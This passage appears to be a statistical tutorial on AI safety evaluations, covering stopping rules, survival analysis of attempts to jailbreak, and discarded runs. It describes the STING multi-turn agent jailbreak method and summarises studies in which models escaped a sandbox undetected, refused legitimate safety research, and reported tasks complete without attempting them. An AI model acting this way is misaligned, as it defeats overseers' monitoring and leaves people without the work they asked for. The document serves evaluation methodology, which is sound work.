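This comparison probably overstates the bias, because trials with unusually good interim results were more likely to end up in the stopped group. The remaining trials would then look a little worse than average even if every trial used a sound method. When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all trials, including the stopped ones, the ratio was 0.85, which is still a substantial exaggeration. The exaggeration was largest in trials with fewer than 500 outcome events, and having a formal stopping rule made no clear difference once they accounted for the number of events. A rule that controls false alarms doesn't automatically correct the estimated size of the effect.

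### Planning the looks in advance

In a group-sequential design, researchers decide beforehand when they will look at the results, and they make the threshold for stopping stricter so that the chance of a false alarm over all the looks is 5%. Pocock's method uses the same threshold at every look. With five looks, a result counts as significant only if its p-value (the chance of a difference at least as large if the treatments were equally good) is below 0.0158. With ten looks, the threshold is 0.0106.

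Pocock applies this to a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma. After five looks, tumours had shrunk in 23 of 67 patients on one combination and 31 of 59 on the other. The p-value was below 0.05 but above 0.0158, so Pocock calls the result "interesting but inconclusive".

O'Brien and Fleming proposed thresholds that are very strict at first and close to the usual threshold by the end. This makes it hard to stop on a handful of early results, and a test that runs to completion needs only slightly more data. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, one interim look with these thresholds raised the maximum sample size from 500 to at most 519. Lan and DeMets later made the method more flexible by letting researchers plan how to divide the 5% risk of a false positive as data accumulate, without fixing the exact times of the looks.

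Here is how such a plan could work for two models. The tester draws 500 goals at random from a larger pool, makes up to ten attempts at each goal on each model, and looks at the results after every 100 goals. Goals on which attacks succeed against both models, or neither, don't affect the difference in ASR@10. Let b be the number of goals on which attacks succeed only against Model A, and c the number on which they succeed only against Model B. The test statistic is

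z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

In a test with one look, the difference is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With five looks, the thresholds are higher:

| Goals tested | b | c | Difference in ASR@10 | z | Pocock threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 18 | 7 | 11.0 points | 2.20 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 200 | 30 | 17 | 6.5 points | 1.90 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 300 | 41 | 27 | 4.7 points | 1.70 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
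| 400 | 53 | 37 | 4.0 points | 1.69 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 500 | 64 | 48 | 3.2 points | 1.51 | 2.41 | 2.04 |

A tester who used 1.96 at every look would stop after 100 goals and report that Model B is safer by 11 points. Under either plan, the tester continues to the end and finds a difference of 3.2 points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 7. With 25 goals in b and c together, z can't pass 1.96 unless the difference is at least 11 points, so if the true difference was small, the early result had to exaggerate it.

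A larger difference could still end the test early. If b were 45 and c were 23 after 300 goals, z would be 2.67, which exceeds both thresholds at that look. If attacks succeeded only against A on 15% of the goals in the pool and only against B on 8%, the O'Brien–Fleming plan would stop by the third look a little under half the time, saving at least 200 goals.

The plan should also make each batch a random selection of goals, because a test that starts with all the hacking goals could stop before it reaches any others. The tester should finish checking the judge's decisions on a batch before looking at the interim results, much as Pocock recommends waiting long enough to see whether each patient responds. Pocock also advises some secrecy about interim results, because they can change how researchers behave. Human attackers who learn that Model A is "losing" might attack it harder, so someone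 else should look at the results.

### Methods that allow a look at any time

Group-sequential designs still require testers to plan their looks at the results. Anytime-valid methods keep the chance of a false alarm below a chosen limit however often the tester looks and whatever the reason for stopping. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains them in terms of gambling. A bettor plays a game that is fair if there is no real difference, so large winnings are evidence that there is one.

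In the example, the bettor could start with one dollar and put half of it on A being easier to break and half on B. Whenever attacks succeed against only one of the models, each half gains 30% if its model was the one that broke and loses 30% if it was the other. The bettor's money is then

½ × (1.3^b × 0.7^c) + ½ × (0.7^b × 1.3^c)

If the models are equally safe, the game is fair, and the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. The tester can therefore check after every goal and stop when the money reaches $20, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm. At the five points in the table, the bettor would have $4.60, $3.00, $1.50, $1.00 and $0.40, so the impressive early result would not have been enough to stop the test.

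This freedom has a cost. After 300 goals, with b and c adding up to 68, the bettor needs a split of 46 to 22, compared with 45 to 23 under the O'Brien–Fleming plan. After 500 goals, with a total of 112, the bettor needs 71 to 41, while 67 to 45 is enough under the plan. A tester who can schedule the looks should probably use the group-sequential design, while the betting method is better suited to a public leaderboard that people check constantly. (The bettor may change the stake during the game, but only on the basis of earlier results.)

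Researchers have started to use these methods to compare AI models. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, tested ten models repeatedly on four benchmarks of ability. On GSM8K, a set of mathematics questions, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in nine cases out of 20, always because of three closely matched models. Their method established which model was better in 41 of the 45 pairs after two complete runs. It also limits the chance of even one false claim across all pairs and every check of the results.

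These conclusions apply only to the questions on the benchmark, and the method requires independent runs. Gao and colleagues warn that different random seeds don't guarantee independence, for example if a company's servers reuse stored answers. They add that one model may be better on some questions and worse on others even when the averages match. In that case, methods that treat the benchmark as a stream of interchangeable questions can produce false claims. This is another reason to draw the goals at random in the betting example.

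Anytime-valid methods can also estimate a single model's rate. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with, say, a 95% chance that every one contains the true rate. A tester can stop as soon as the interval is narrow enough, whereas an ordinary 95% interval may miss the true rate more than 5% of the time if testing stops this way. They also tried to speed up testing by choosing the most informative questions, but choosing at random worked better on some datasets.

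Stopping early could save a considerable number of model calls. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), which proposes a Bayesian stopping method, calculates that testing one model on 200 tasks, each with 1,000 items repeated five times, requires a million calls. The choice of stopping rule can still matter with Bayesian methods. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Bayes factors (a Bayesian measure of evidence) are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions, contrary to popular belief.

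### Keeping the search for flaws separate

Strict stopping rules make little sense for a team that only wants to find and fix flaws. If an expert notices a promising weakness, the team should pursue it, even if that means spending three times as long on one model as on another. The team should also be free to abandon an unproductive line of attack or stop once it has found something serious enough to report. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that the AI Security Institute's findings help developers strengthen their safeguards.

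A team can both explore attacks and compare models if it finishes exploring before the comparison starts. During exploration, the testers attack the models however they like and record the time spent on each. They then fix the attacks, the model versions and the stopping rule, and run the comparison on new goals. Successes from the exploration don't count toward the comparison, because the testers chose when to stop looking for them. The testers still need to spend equal effort on each model when developing the attacks used in the comparison.

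A team may also find a serious flaw during the comparison. In medicine, continuing a trial after one treatment is clearly better can harm the patients who receive the other. A team testing a model can usually avoid this conflict by telling the developer about the flaw immediately and finishing the comparison on the original version. If the developer changes the model before the test ends, the team should report results for the two versions separately or start again, because the combined results wouldn't describe either version.

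## Analysing attempts to failure with survival curves

A tester who stops at the first success on each goal records how many attempts it took, such as 7 for one goal and 31 for another. Some goals have no number, either because the model did not fail within the budget or because something else ended the run early. Medical researchers get similar data when they follow patients after a diagnosis and some are still alive when the study closes. Survival analysis is the set of statistical methods for such data. In a safety test, a model "survives" on a goal until it fails, and time is usually measured in attempts.

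### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let T be the attempt on which a model first fails at a goal. The survival function is the probability that the model holds through t attempts:

S(t) = P(T > t)

This equals 1 − ASR@t, so a survival curve is a success-versus-budget curve turned upside down.

The hazard is the chance that the model fails at a given attempt, given that it has not failed before:

h(t) = P(T = t, given that T ≥ t)

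To survive t attempts, a model has to survive each one in turn, so

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

If the hazard is p at every attempt, this becomes (1 − p)^t, and 1 minus that is the constant-p formula for ASR@t.

A run is censored when observation ends before the failure occurs, so the tester knows only that T is larger than the number of attempts made. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a tutorial for cancer researchers, lists three ways this can happen. The study may close, the researchers may lose touch with the patient, or a different event may make further follow-up impossible. In a safety test, the budget may run out, the testing software may crash, or the company that runs the model may suspend the attacker's account.

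Suppose a tester makes up to 20 attempts at each of ten goals on two models:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts on which the model failed | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 4, 6, 8, 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 |
| Goals that held for all 20 attempts | 6 | 2 |
| ASR@20 | 40% | 80% |
| Mean attempts, among goals where an attack succeeded | 2 | 11 |

The last row leaves out the goals on which every attempt failed, and A has three times as many of those as B, even though the row makes B look more than five times as hard to break.

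### The Kaplan-Meier estimate

The Kaplan-Meier method estimates the survival curve from runs of different lengths. At each attempt k, the tester counts the goals at risk, n, meaning those where the model has not failed and the run is still going. The tester also counts the failures on that attempt, d. The share of goals at risk that hold is 1 − d/n, and the survival estimate is the product of these shares:

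Ŝ(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every attempt up to t

For Model A, the calculation is

| Attempt | At risk | Failures | Share that hold | Survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 | 70% |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 60% |

Nothing fails after the third attempt, so the curve stays at 60%.

Now suppose the tester's computing allowance runs out and cuts off two of the six unbroken runs after attempt 2. *Using interpretable survival analysis to assess hospital length of stay* explains that the number at risk must exclude censored cases as well as failures, so only five goals are at risk at attempt 3. One of them fails, so the survival estimate is 70% × 4/5 = 56%, and the estimated ASR@3 rises from 40% to 44%.

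The extra 4 points come from the method's assumption that the two missing runs would have failed at attempt 3 at the same rate as the five that continued, which is one in five. That adds 0.4 of a failure to the four that the tester saw.

In this case the assumption was wrong, because both runs would have held. Counting them as held would have given the right answer, 40%, but a tester doesn't know in advance which runs will hold. If the two runs were chosen at random from the seven still unbroken after attempt 2, there would be a 2/7 chance that they included the one that would fail at attempt 3. The tester would then see no failure at that attempt, and the Kaplan-Meier estimate would be 30% instead of 44%. The average estimate is 5/7 × 44% + 2/7 × 30% = 40%, which is the true figure. Counting cut-off runs as held would give an average of 37%, and dropping them would give 46%.

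(With ten goals, none of these estimates is precise. The 95% interval around the original 40% runs from about 17% to 75%.)

### When a plain curve is enough

If every run either fails or uses the full budget, the Kaplan-Meier estimate equals a simple proportion. In the table for Model A, the fractions cancel, since 9/10 × 7/9 × 6/7 = 6/10. A tester with such data can plot ASR@k without a special method. Even if some runs are cut off early, the plain rates are correct up to the shortest cut-off. For example, if the budget is 100 and every unbroken run reached at least 60 attempts, ASR@60 is still a simple proportion.

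Kaplan-Meier estimates are useful when runs differ in length by design. *SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for training models that accept images to stay safe over long conversations. Its 3,227 test dialogues had between one and ten turns, so a two-turn dialogue could not show what would happen on the eighth. Before this training, the smaller of two models gave an unsafe answer in 82% of dialogues, while the Kaplan-Meier estimate implied that 94% would fail by turn 8. After training, both figures were about 32%. Different thresholds for "unsafe" may explain some of the gap between 82% and 94%, but short dialogues would also make the first figure lower than the second.

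The survival curves also depend on an unusual definition of failure. The judge scored safety from −3 to 3, and a dialogue failed at the first score below 2. The judge's instructions give a bare refusal a score of 0, so a model could fail by refusing too curtly. When the researchers lowered the threshold so that only harmful answers counted as failures, 9% of dialogues survived ten turns without the training and 80% survived with it. The training clearly helped, but the original curves are not comparable with curves from a test that counts a bare refusal as safe.

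### Runs that end because of how the attack was going

The Kaplan-Meier method works only if censoring is uninformative, meaning that the runs that end early would have been as likely to fail later as the runs that continue. A crash caused by a power cut probably meets this condition, but an account suspension may not, because a company is more likely to notice an attacker who is making progress.

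Suppose an attacker uses a separate account for each of 100 goals, with up to ten attempts per goal. Attacks succeed on 20 goals within five attempts. The company then suspends the accounts for 20 of the other 80 goals because its monitoring software detects the model starting to comply. Without the suspensions, attacks would have succeeded on ten of those 20 goals by the tenth attempt. Attacks succeed on six of the remaining 60 goals.

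| Quantity | Calculation | ASR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Success if the company never suspended accounts | (20 + 10 + 6)/100 | 36% |
| Kaplan-Meier, treating suspensions as censoring | 1 − 0.80 × 54/60 | 28% |
| Success with the suspensions in place | (20 + 6)/100 | 26% |

The Kaplan-Meier estimate assumes that the suspended attacks were no more promising than the others, so it is too low for the model without its monitoring. The tester can't calculate the 36% from the test itself, but can say that the rate is between 26%, if none of the 20 suspended attacks would have succeeded, and 46%, if all of them would have. Clark and colleagues say that standard survival methods are invalid when censoring is informative, but that the bias is likely to be very small if researchers lose track of only a few patients.

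A suspension can also be treated as a competing event, meaning one that prevents the failure from happening at all. This is natural if the tester wants to measure the security of the whole service, including its monitoring. The right quantity is then the cumulative incidence. For each attempt, the tester multiplies the share of goals that had neither a failure nor a suspension before that attempt by the share of those goals that fail on it, then adds up the results. In the example this gives 26%, the same as a simple count out of 100, because no run ended for any other reason.

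The choice between 26% and 36% depends on the estimand. The first figure is relevant to someone worried about attacks through the company's website, and the second to someone worried that the model will leak and run without monitoring. The 28% figure measures neither risk, and it can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second company never suspends accounts, and attacks on its model succeed on 30% of goals. The first company's model would look safer at 28%, although attacks would succeed on 36% of goals without its monitoring.

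### Why crossing curves are hard to compare

In the ten-goal example, B holds on more goals at first and A holds on more goals later:

| Attempts | Goals where A holds | Goals where B holds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 100% |
| 10 | 60% | 60% |
| 15 | 60% | 40% |
| 20 | 60% | 20% |

The log-rank test is the usual way to compare two survival curves. For each attempt at which a failure occurs, it calculates the number of failures expected on each model if both were equally likely to fail. At attempt 1, ten goals are at risk on each model and there is one failure, so the expected number is 0.5 for each. At attempt 18, six goals are at risk on A and three on B, and there is again one failure, so the expected number is 6/9 for A and 3/9 for B.

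Adding these up gives 5.84 expected failures for A, which had 4, and 6.16 for B, which had 8. The test statistic is

(4 − 5.84)²/5.84 + (8 − 6.16)²/6.16 = 1.1

and the p-value is about 0.29, so the difference is not significant. This partly reflects the small number of goals, but the test also adds together two opposite effects. In the first three attempts, A had four failures when 1.9 were expected. After that it had none when 4.0 were expected.

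The same totals give an estimate of the hazard ratio, A's hazard divided by B's, of (4/5.84)/(8/6.16) = 0.53. Only A failed in the first three attempts and only B failed afterwards, so this ratio doesn't mean that A was about half as likely as B to fail at any given attempt.

Testing more goals doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the tester had used 100 goals per model, with failures in the same proportions, but had stopped after ten attempts. Each model would have failed on 40 goals, A within three attempts and B between the fourth and the tenth. The log-rank p-value would be about 0.28 and the hazard ratio 1.27, so A would look slightly worse. With 20 attempts, the p-value would be below 0.001 and the hazard ratio 0.53, so A would look much better.

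Researchers usually estimate hazard ratios with a Cox model, which can also adjust for other factors. It assumes that

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

where h₀(t) is a baseline hazard that can have any shape, x might be 0 for one model and 1 for the other, and exp(β) is the hazard ratio. The ratio has to be the same at every attempt, an assumption called proportional hazards. If one model's hazard were always twice the other's, its survival curve would always be lower, so curves that truly cross violate the assumption. The estimated ratio is then a kind of weighted average, and *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* explains that the weights depend on how long the study lasted and when censoring occurred.

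Medical researchers often ignore this. *Statistical Inference Methods for Two Crossing Survival Curves* cites a review of 175 survival studies in which the curves crossed in 47%. Of those, 70% used the log-rank test and only 31% reported checking for proportional hazards. *Which test for crossing survival curves?* (Dormuth, Liu and colleagues, 2022) notes that the log-rank test is still the standard, even though it can be poor at detecting differences when hazards are not proportional.

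AI models can also differ in when they tend to fail. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted the marshmallow test, a psychology experiment in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. Eight fairly old models completed 84,540 runs, with 20 chances to take the smaller reward in each run. The models took it in 17.6% of runs. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 tended to give in early. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had both early and late peaks, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had low, nearly flat hazards. Taking a marshmallow is harmless, but unsafe behaviour might follow similar patterns.

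Bogdanov and colleagues also fitted a hazard model designed for separate steps:

log(h(t)/(1 − h(t))) = α(t) + βx

This approach suits safety tests better than the basic Cox model, which treats time as continuous and has to approximate when many goals fail on the same attempt. The pooled version still assumes each factor has the same effect at all 20 steps. For example, telling a model to act as a child rather than an adult multiplied the odds of failure by 8.65. That may be a useful average, but it can't show whether the instruction mattered mostly at the beginning or at the end.

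Model rankings can also differ between early and late turns in a test with only three turns. In *TAF-MED* (2026), users who said they intended to treat themselves asked eight models for medical guidance. Unsafe guidance appeared in 26.4% of first answers. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first answer, 61.4% had unsafe guidance later. That share was lowest for Grok 4.3 (24.4%) and highest for Gemini 2.5 Pro (96.2%). Four of the 28 pairs of models reversed order between first-answer failures and later failures.

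A survival curve counts only the first failure, and *TAF-MED* also shows why this matters. The share of unsafe answers rose to 63.0% on the second turn and fell to 53.1% on the third, so some models became safer again. A survival curve wouldn't rise to reflect that recovery, which is sensible if the user already has the dangerous guidance.

### Restricted means

When hazards are not proportional, Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, suggest comparing the average survival time up to a fixed limit. For attempts, this is the average number before the model fails, with goals that hold counted at the limit. With a limit of 20 attempts, the restricted means are

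- Model A: (1 + 2 + 2 + 3 + 6 × 20)/10 = 12.8
- Model B: (4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 + 14 + 16 + 18 + 2 × 20)/10 = 12.8

A's early failures exactly balance B's more numerous later ones. The restricted mean is also the area under the survival curve, so dividing 12.8 by 20 gives the curve's average height, 64%. This is the average chance that an attacker fails to achieve a goal when the attacker's budget is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 19 attempts.

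A restricted mean doesn't require proportional hazards, and it can be estimated from censored data as long as the Kaplan-Meier curve reaches the limit. But the choice of limit can change which model looks safer. With a limit of 10 attempts, the restricted means are 6.8 for A and 8.8 for B, so B looks safer. If the tester continued to 40 attempts and saw no more failures, the restricted means with a limit of 40 would be 24.8 for A and 16.8 for B, so A would look safer. The tester should fix the limit in advance, based on how persistent a realistic attacker would be, and also publish the curves.

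### STING: jailbreaks of AI agents

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) applied survival analysis to jailbreaks of AI agents. Its automated attacker, STING, invents a harmless-looking persona, divides a harmful task into steps, and talks the agent through them one by one, adapting when the agent refuses. Each such plan is a strategy and can last up to ten turns. STING tries up to ten strategies on each prompt and stops at the first one that completes every step. The analysis therefore measures time in strategies, not turns.

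The prompts came from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for agents, and consisted of 44 tasks with four wordings each. The researchers plotted discovery curves, which show the share of prompts with a successful attack after each number of strategies. The five models kept the same order at different strategy budgets:

| Model | ASR within ten strategies | AgentHarm score, up to five strategies | AgentHarm score, up to ten |
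|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 85% | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68% | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60% | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 44% | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 28.0 | 32.3 |

(The ASRs for DeepSeek and Claude are averages of the published rates for prompts with and without hints about which tools to use.)

The researchers estimated the curves with the Kaplan-Meier method, but every run either ended in a jailbreak or used all ten strategies, so ASR@k would give the same curves. Their confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats the 176 prompts as independent although they describe only 44 tasks.

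To summarise each curve, Talokar and colleagues propose the restricted mean jailbreak discovery (RMJD), which adds up the ASR at every budget from one strategy to the maximum:

RMJD = ASR@1 + ASR@2 + … + ASR@10

A higher RMJD means that attacks succeed sooner, on more prompts, or both. An RMJD of 2 could mean that attacks succeed on 20% of prompts with the first strategy and on no others, or on 40% of prompts with the sixth strategy.

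The RMJD is close to the attempt limit minus the restricted mean, but it also counts failures on the last attempt. With the same formula and 20 attempts, A would score 7.6 and B 8.0 in the ten-goal example, so they would no longer tie. The restricted mean is 12.8 for both because it treats a failure on attempt 20 the same as no failure. Both conventions are reasonable, but they can't be mixed in one comparison.

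The AgentHarm score in the table gives partial credit for each part of a harmful task that the agent carries out with its tools. For each prompt, the researchers reported the highest score over the strategies they ran. Because STING stops at the first jailbreak, the reported score comes from a single strategy if the first one succeeds, but is the highest of ten if none succeeds.

Stopping early matters because a successful jailbreak can have a low AgentHarm score. Some models completed the steps from their own knowledge without using the tools, which counted as a successful attack but earned little credit on the benchmark. Suppose one model is jailbroken by the first strategy with a score of 60, but would have reached 90 on a later one. Another model never completes a whole plan, but its best partial score over ten strategies is 70. The second model then looks more harmful. Early stopping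 probably makes the gap between Qwen3-Next and Claude Sonnet 4.5 look smaller than it would if both faced all ten strategies. Running all ten on a sample of prompts would measure the size of this effect.

The researchers also used a Cox model to test whether attacks work better in six other languages than in English. They gave each harmful task its own baseline hazard so that differences in task difficulty would not affect the result. The same approach would suit a comparison of two models on the same list of goals, because an ordinary log-rank test does not account for the pairing of results by goal.

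Five of the 18 hazard ratios had 95% intervals that excluded 1:

| Model and language | 95% interval for the hazard ratio, compared with English |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, French | 1.04 to 1.64 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Ukrainian | 1.11 to 1.79 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Urdu | 1.18 to 2.08 |
| Qwen3-Next, Hindi | 0.62 to 0.98 |
| Qwen3-Next, Telugu | 0.44 to 0.74 |

Even if language made no difference, about one of the 18 intervals would exclude 1 by chance, so the results for French and Hindi are weak evidence. The paper's conclusion that other languages do not consistently make agents easier to jailbreak seems right.

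A hazard ratio can make a difference look larger than the success rates do. The middle of the hazard ratio's interval for Urdu is about 1.6, but attacks on Gemini succeeded on 69% of prompts in Urdu and 60% in English. A low hazard ratio also doesn't necessarily mean a model is safer. The researchers found that Qwen3-Next often tried to carry out the harmful task in Hindi and Telugu but used its tools too clumsily to finish it.

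Talokar and colleagues also counted how often an attack succeeded in at least one of the seven languages. For GPT-5.1 this was 77%, although the rate in each language was between 44% and 53%. They present the 77% as the risk from an attacker who can switch languages, but such an attacker also has up to 70 runs per prompt instead of ten. To separate the effect of switching languages from that of extra runs, a tester would need to compare the 77% with the success rate over 70 runs in English.

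### The time-to-inconsistency study

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, studied how long models stick to correct answers under pressure. They asked nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, questions from a set of 700 on academic subjects. The user then challenged each answer up to eight times, for example by asking "Are you sure?" or claiming to be an expert. They treated the first wrong answer as the event and censored conversations that stayed correct for all eight rounds. The data covered 36,951 turns.

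The researchers used several survival models to predict when a conversation would fail. One predictor was prompt-to-prompt drift, the change in meaning between one user message and the next. For GPT-4o, the Cox model gave drift a hazard ratio of about 4.7. But a check for proportional hazards found that the effect of drift changed over the conversation (p = 0.032 in the simpler model and 0.021 in the fuller one). The evidence of such a change was stronger for the terms that let the effect of drift differ between models (p = 0.003). Li and colleagues therefore treat their hazard ratios as descriptions of average effects, which is a good way to read them. The paper gives no separate proportional hazards check for the overall differences between models, which a safety ranking would need.

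As an alternative to Cox models, the study used accelerated failure time models, which assume that a factor lengthens or shortens the time to failure by some proportion. For GPT-4o, prompt-to-prompt drift shortened the expected time to about 15% of what it would otherwise be. The average prediction error of these models was 0.18, compared with 0.34 for the Cox models.

Part of this improvement looks implausible. In the eighth round, one of the accelerated failure time models had an error of 0.000, which suggests that something in the method revealed the outcome, possibly drift totals that grow with the number of rounds a conversation survives. A similar problem might explain the paper's surprising claim that drift accumulated over a whole conversation protects a model from failing. That claim is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated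 drift failed soonest.

The main difficulty in comparing models is that the study kept only conversations in which the first answer was correct, so each model had a different set of questions. Suppose the weak and strong models from the earlier sycophancy example both have a hazard of 5% per round on easy questions and 30% on hard ones. Hard questions make up 10% of the weak model's correct first answers and 44% of the strong model's. After eight rounds, 60% of the weak model's answers survive, compared with 39% of the strong model's.

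The hazards would not be proportional either. In the first round, the strong model's overall hazard is 16% and the weak model's is 7.5%, a ratio of 2.1. By the eighth round, most of the hard questions have dropped out of both groups, and the ratio is down to 1.3. Neither model's behaviour on any question has changed, but someone who looked only at the curves might conclude that the strong model fails quickly at first and then becomes more resistant.

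Kaplan-Meier curves, Cox models and restricted means all take the list of questions as given, so none of them by itself corrects for differences between the models' question lists. Li and colleagues include four levels of difficulty and the subject of each question in their models, which should remove some of the bias. Drawing the curves only on the questions the lists share, or weighting them by difficulty, would give a more direct comparison.

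## Accounting for discarded runs and excluded models

Some runs may not produce a usable result, even when the tester has fixed the goals, the budget and the method of analysis. The software crashes, the model refuses to take part, or the judge can't interpret an answer. Testers often drop such runs and calculate the rate from the rest.

Suppose a tester runs Models P and Q 100 times each. P produces 10 harmful results, 60 safe ones and 30 invalid runs. Q produces 12 harmful results and 88 safe ones.

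| Treatment of the invalid runs | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 10/70 = 14% | 12% |
| Keep them in a fixed denominator, as not harmful | 10/100 = 10% | 12% |
| Assume that all would have been harmful | 40/100 = 40% | 12% |

P looks worse than Q if the tester drops the invalid runs and better if the tester keeps them in the denominator. If r is the share of the 30 invalid runs that would have been harmful, P's rate is

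(10 + 30r)/100

Dropping the 30 runs assumes that 14% of them would have been harmful, the same rate as among the valid runs, while using the fixed denominator assumes that none would have been. Without any assumption, the tester can say only that P's rate is between 10% and 40%, a range known as worst-case bounds. The two models tie if two of the 30 runs would have been harmful.

(The two-point gaps are well within sampling noise, but even with 10,000 runs per model, the bounds would be as far apart if 30% of P's runs were still invalid.)

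The fixed denominator is right if the goal is to estimate how often a run ends in harm and the same breakdowns would happen in real use. A model that garbles its commands in a test will probably garble them for a criminal too, but a crash in the tester's own software would not prevent harm in real use.

### Why the run was invalid

Dropping runs does little damage if the reason has nothing to do with the behaviour under test. Many common reasons do have something to do with it:

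| Reason for dropping | Possible link to the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Crash | Long attacks use more memory, and attacks that are working tend to run longer |
| Timeout | Carrying out a harmful task takes longer than refusing it |
| Unreadable answer | A refusal often ignores the required format |
| Incoherent answer | Training that makes a model harmful may also damage its writing |
| Refusal to take the test | The model may refuse the tasks on which it would otherwise misbehave |
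| Mention of being tested | The model may act differently when it suspects a test |
| Failed entry check for a whole model | Weak models fail more often, and their safety may differ too |

The bias can go either way. Dropping timeouts tends to remove harmful runs, while dropping unreadable refusals removes safe ones.

Repeating an invalid run until it produces a result doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a model complies with a certain request half of the time, and times out in half of the runs in which it complies. 100 runs would then produce 50 refusals, 25 harmful results and 25 timeouts. A tester who repeats each timeout until the run finishes will find that the model complies only a third of the time, because each repeat gives it another chance to refuse, and refusals don't time out. A longer time limit would address the cause.

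### Missing-data methods from clinical trials

Medical researchers also lose results, for example when patients move away or skip an appointment. Statisticians distinguish three situations. Data are *missing completely at random* if the lost results are like a random sample of all the results, as they might be after a power cut. They are *missing at random*, a confusing name, if the chance of losing a result depends only on things the researcher has recorded. They are *missing not at random* if that chance also depends on the lost result itself.

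P's 30 invalid runs could all be timeouts on long tasks:

| P's tasks | Harmful | Safe | Invalid | Harmful share of valid runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short | 2 | 48 | 0 | 4% |
| 50 long | 8 | 12 | 30 | 40% |

If the timeouts depend only on the length of the task, the results are missing at random, and the best guess is that 40% of the 30 lost runs would have been harmful. That adds 12 harmful runs to the ten the tester saw, so P's rate is 22%. Dropping the invalid runs gave 14% because it removed most of the long tasks, on which P is much more dangerous.

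The tester can't tell from the data whether this assumption is true. The model may also time out more often when it complies, in which case 22% is too low. A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation under different assumptions to see how much the result changes. If the lost runs were anywhere from half to one and a half times as likely to be harmful as the valid long runs, r would lie between 20% and 60%, and P's rate would lie between 16% and 28%, still above Q's 12%. The tester can also report the tipping point, the assumption at which the ranking changes. Here P looks safer only if fewer than two of the 30 lost runs would have been harmful, which is hard to believe when eight of the 20 valid long runs were.

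Worst-case bounds need no assumptions about the missing runs, but they quickly become too wide to be useful. If two models are each missing 10% of their runs, the bounds on the difference between them span 20 percentage points. The bounds work best when few runs are missing or the gap between the models is large. It is usually better to recover some of the lost results, for instance by reading the partial transcripts to see whether the model had begun to comply.

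### Refusals and conversations that start again

A refusal is the safe outcome in a jailbreak test, but in other tests it leaves open whether the model would have misbehaved had it done the task. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when they worked as assistants inside an AI company. They found no confirmed sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused the work, for example when its aim was to reduce a model's tendency to preserve itself.

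A model that refuses a task has not sabotaged it, but the refusal doesn't show what the model would have done if it had accepted. How refusals are counted matters even when the measured sabotage rate is zero. If 300 independent runs contain no sabotage, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 1%. If the model refused in 200 of those runs and only the other 100 count, the limit rises to about 3%.

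Whether a run counts as a refusal can also depend on how many times the tester reminds the model to continue. In some of the tests by Souly and colleagues, the model worked without a user, and an automated evaluator had to remind it at least five times before giving up on a conversation. Both Claude models sometimes began the task after two or three reminders. They also often reported the task as complete without attempting it, so a program that checked only for the completion signal would have counted those runs as valid.

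The evaluator could also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try a different approach, which it often did after a refusal or a remark about being tested. Each return creates a new branch, and the abandoned branch is in effect a discarded run. For 100 scenarios, the results might be

- 60 in which the model accepts the task immediately
- 30 in which it refuses, then accepts on a second branch
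- 10 in which it refuses on both branches

The refusal rate is 10% if only the last branch counts, 40% if a refusal on any branch counts, and 25% if the tester averages the share of branches with a refusal in each scenario. Souly and colleagues keep these three measures separate. The last-branch rate partly reflects how well the evaluator finds an approach that the model accepts, so it is a poor basis for comparing how readily models refuse.

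Excluding refusals can be reasonable if the published success rate is clearly labelled as covering only runs in which the model made an attempt. In another AISI test, the task was to escape a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, without setting off an alarm. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off succeeded in 45% of the runs in which it tried. It refused in 64% of all runs, so it succeeded in about 16% of the total. A model code-named DERWENT succeeded in 32% of its attempts, so its success rate over all runs would be higher than Mythos 5.2's if it refused in less than about half of them.

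### Coherence filters

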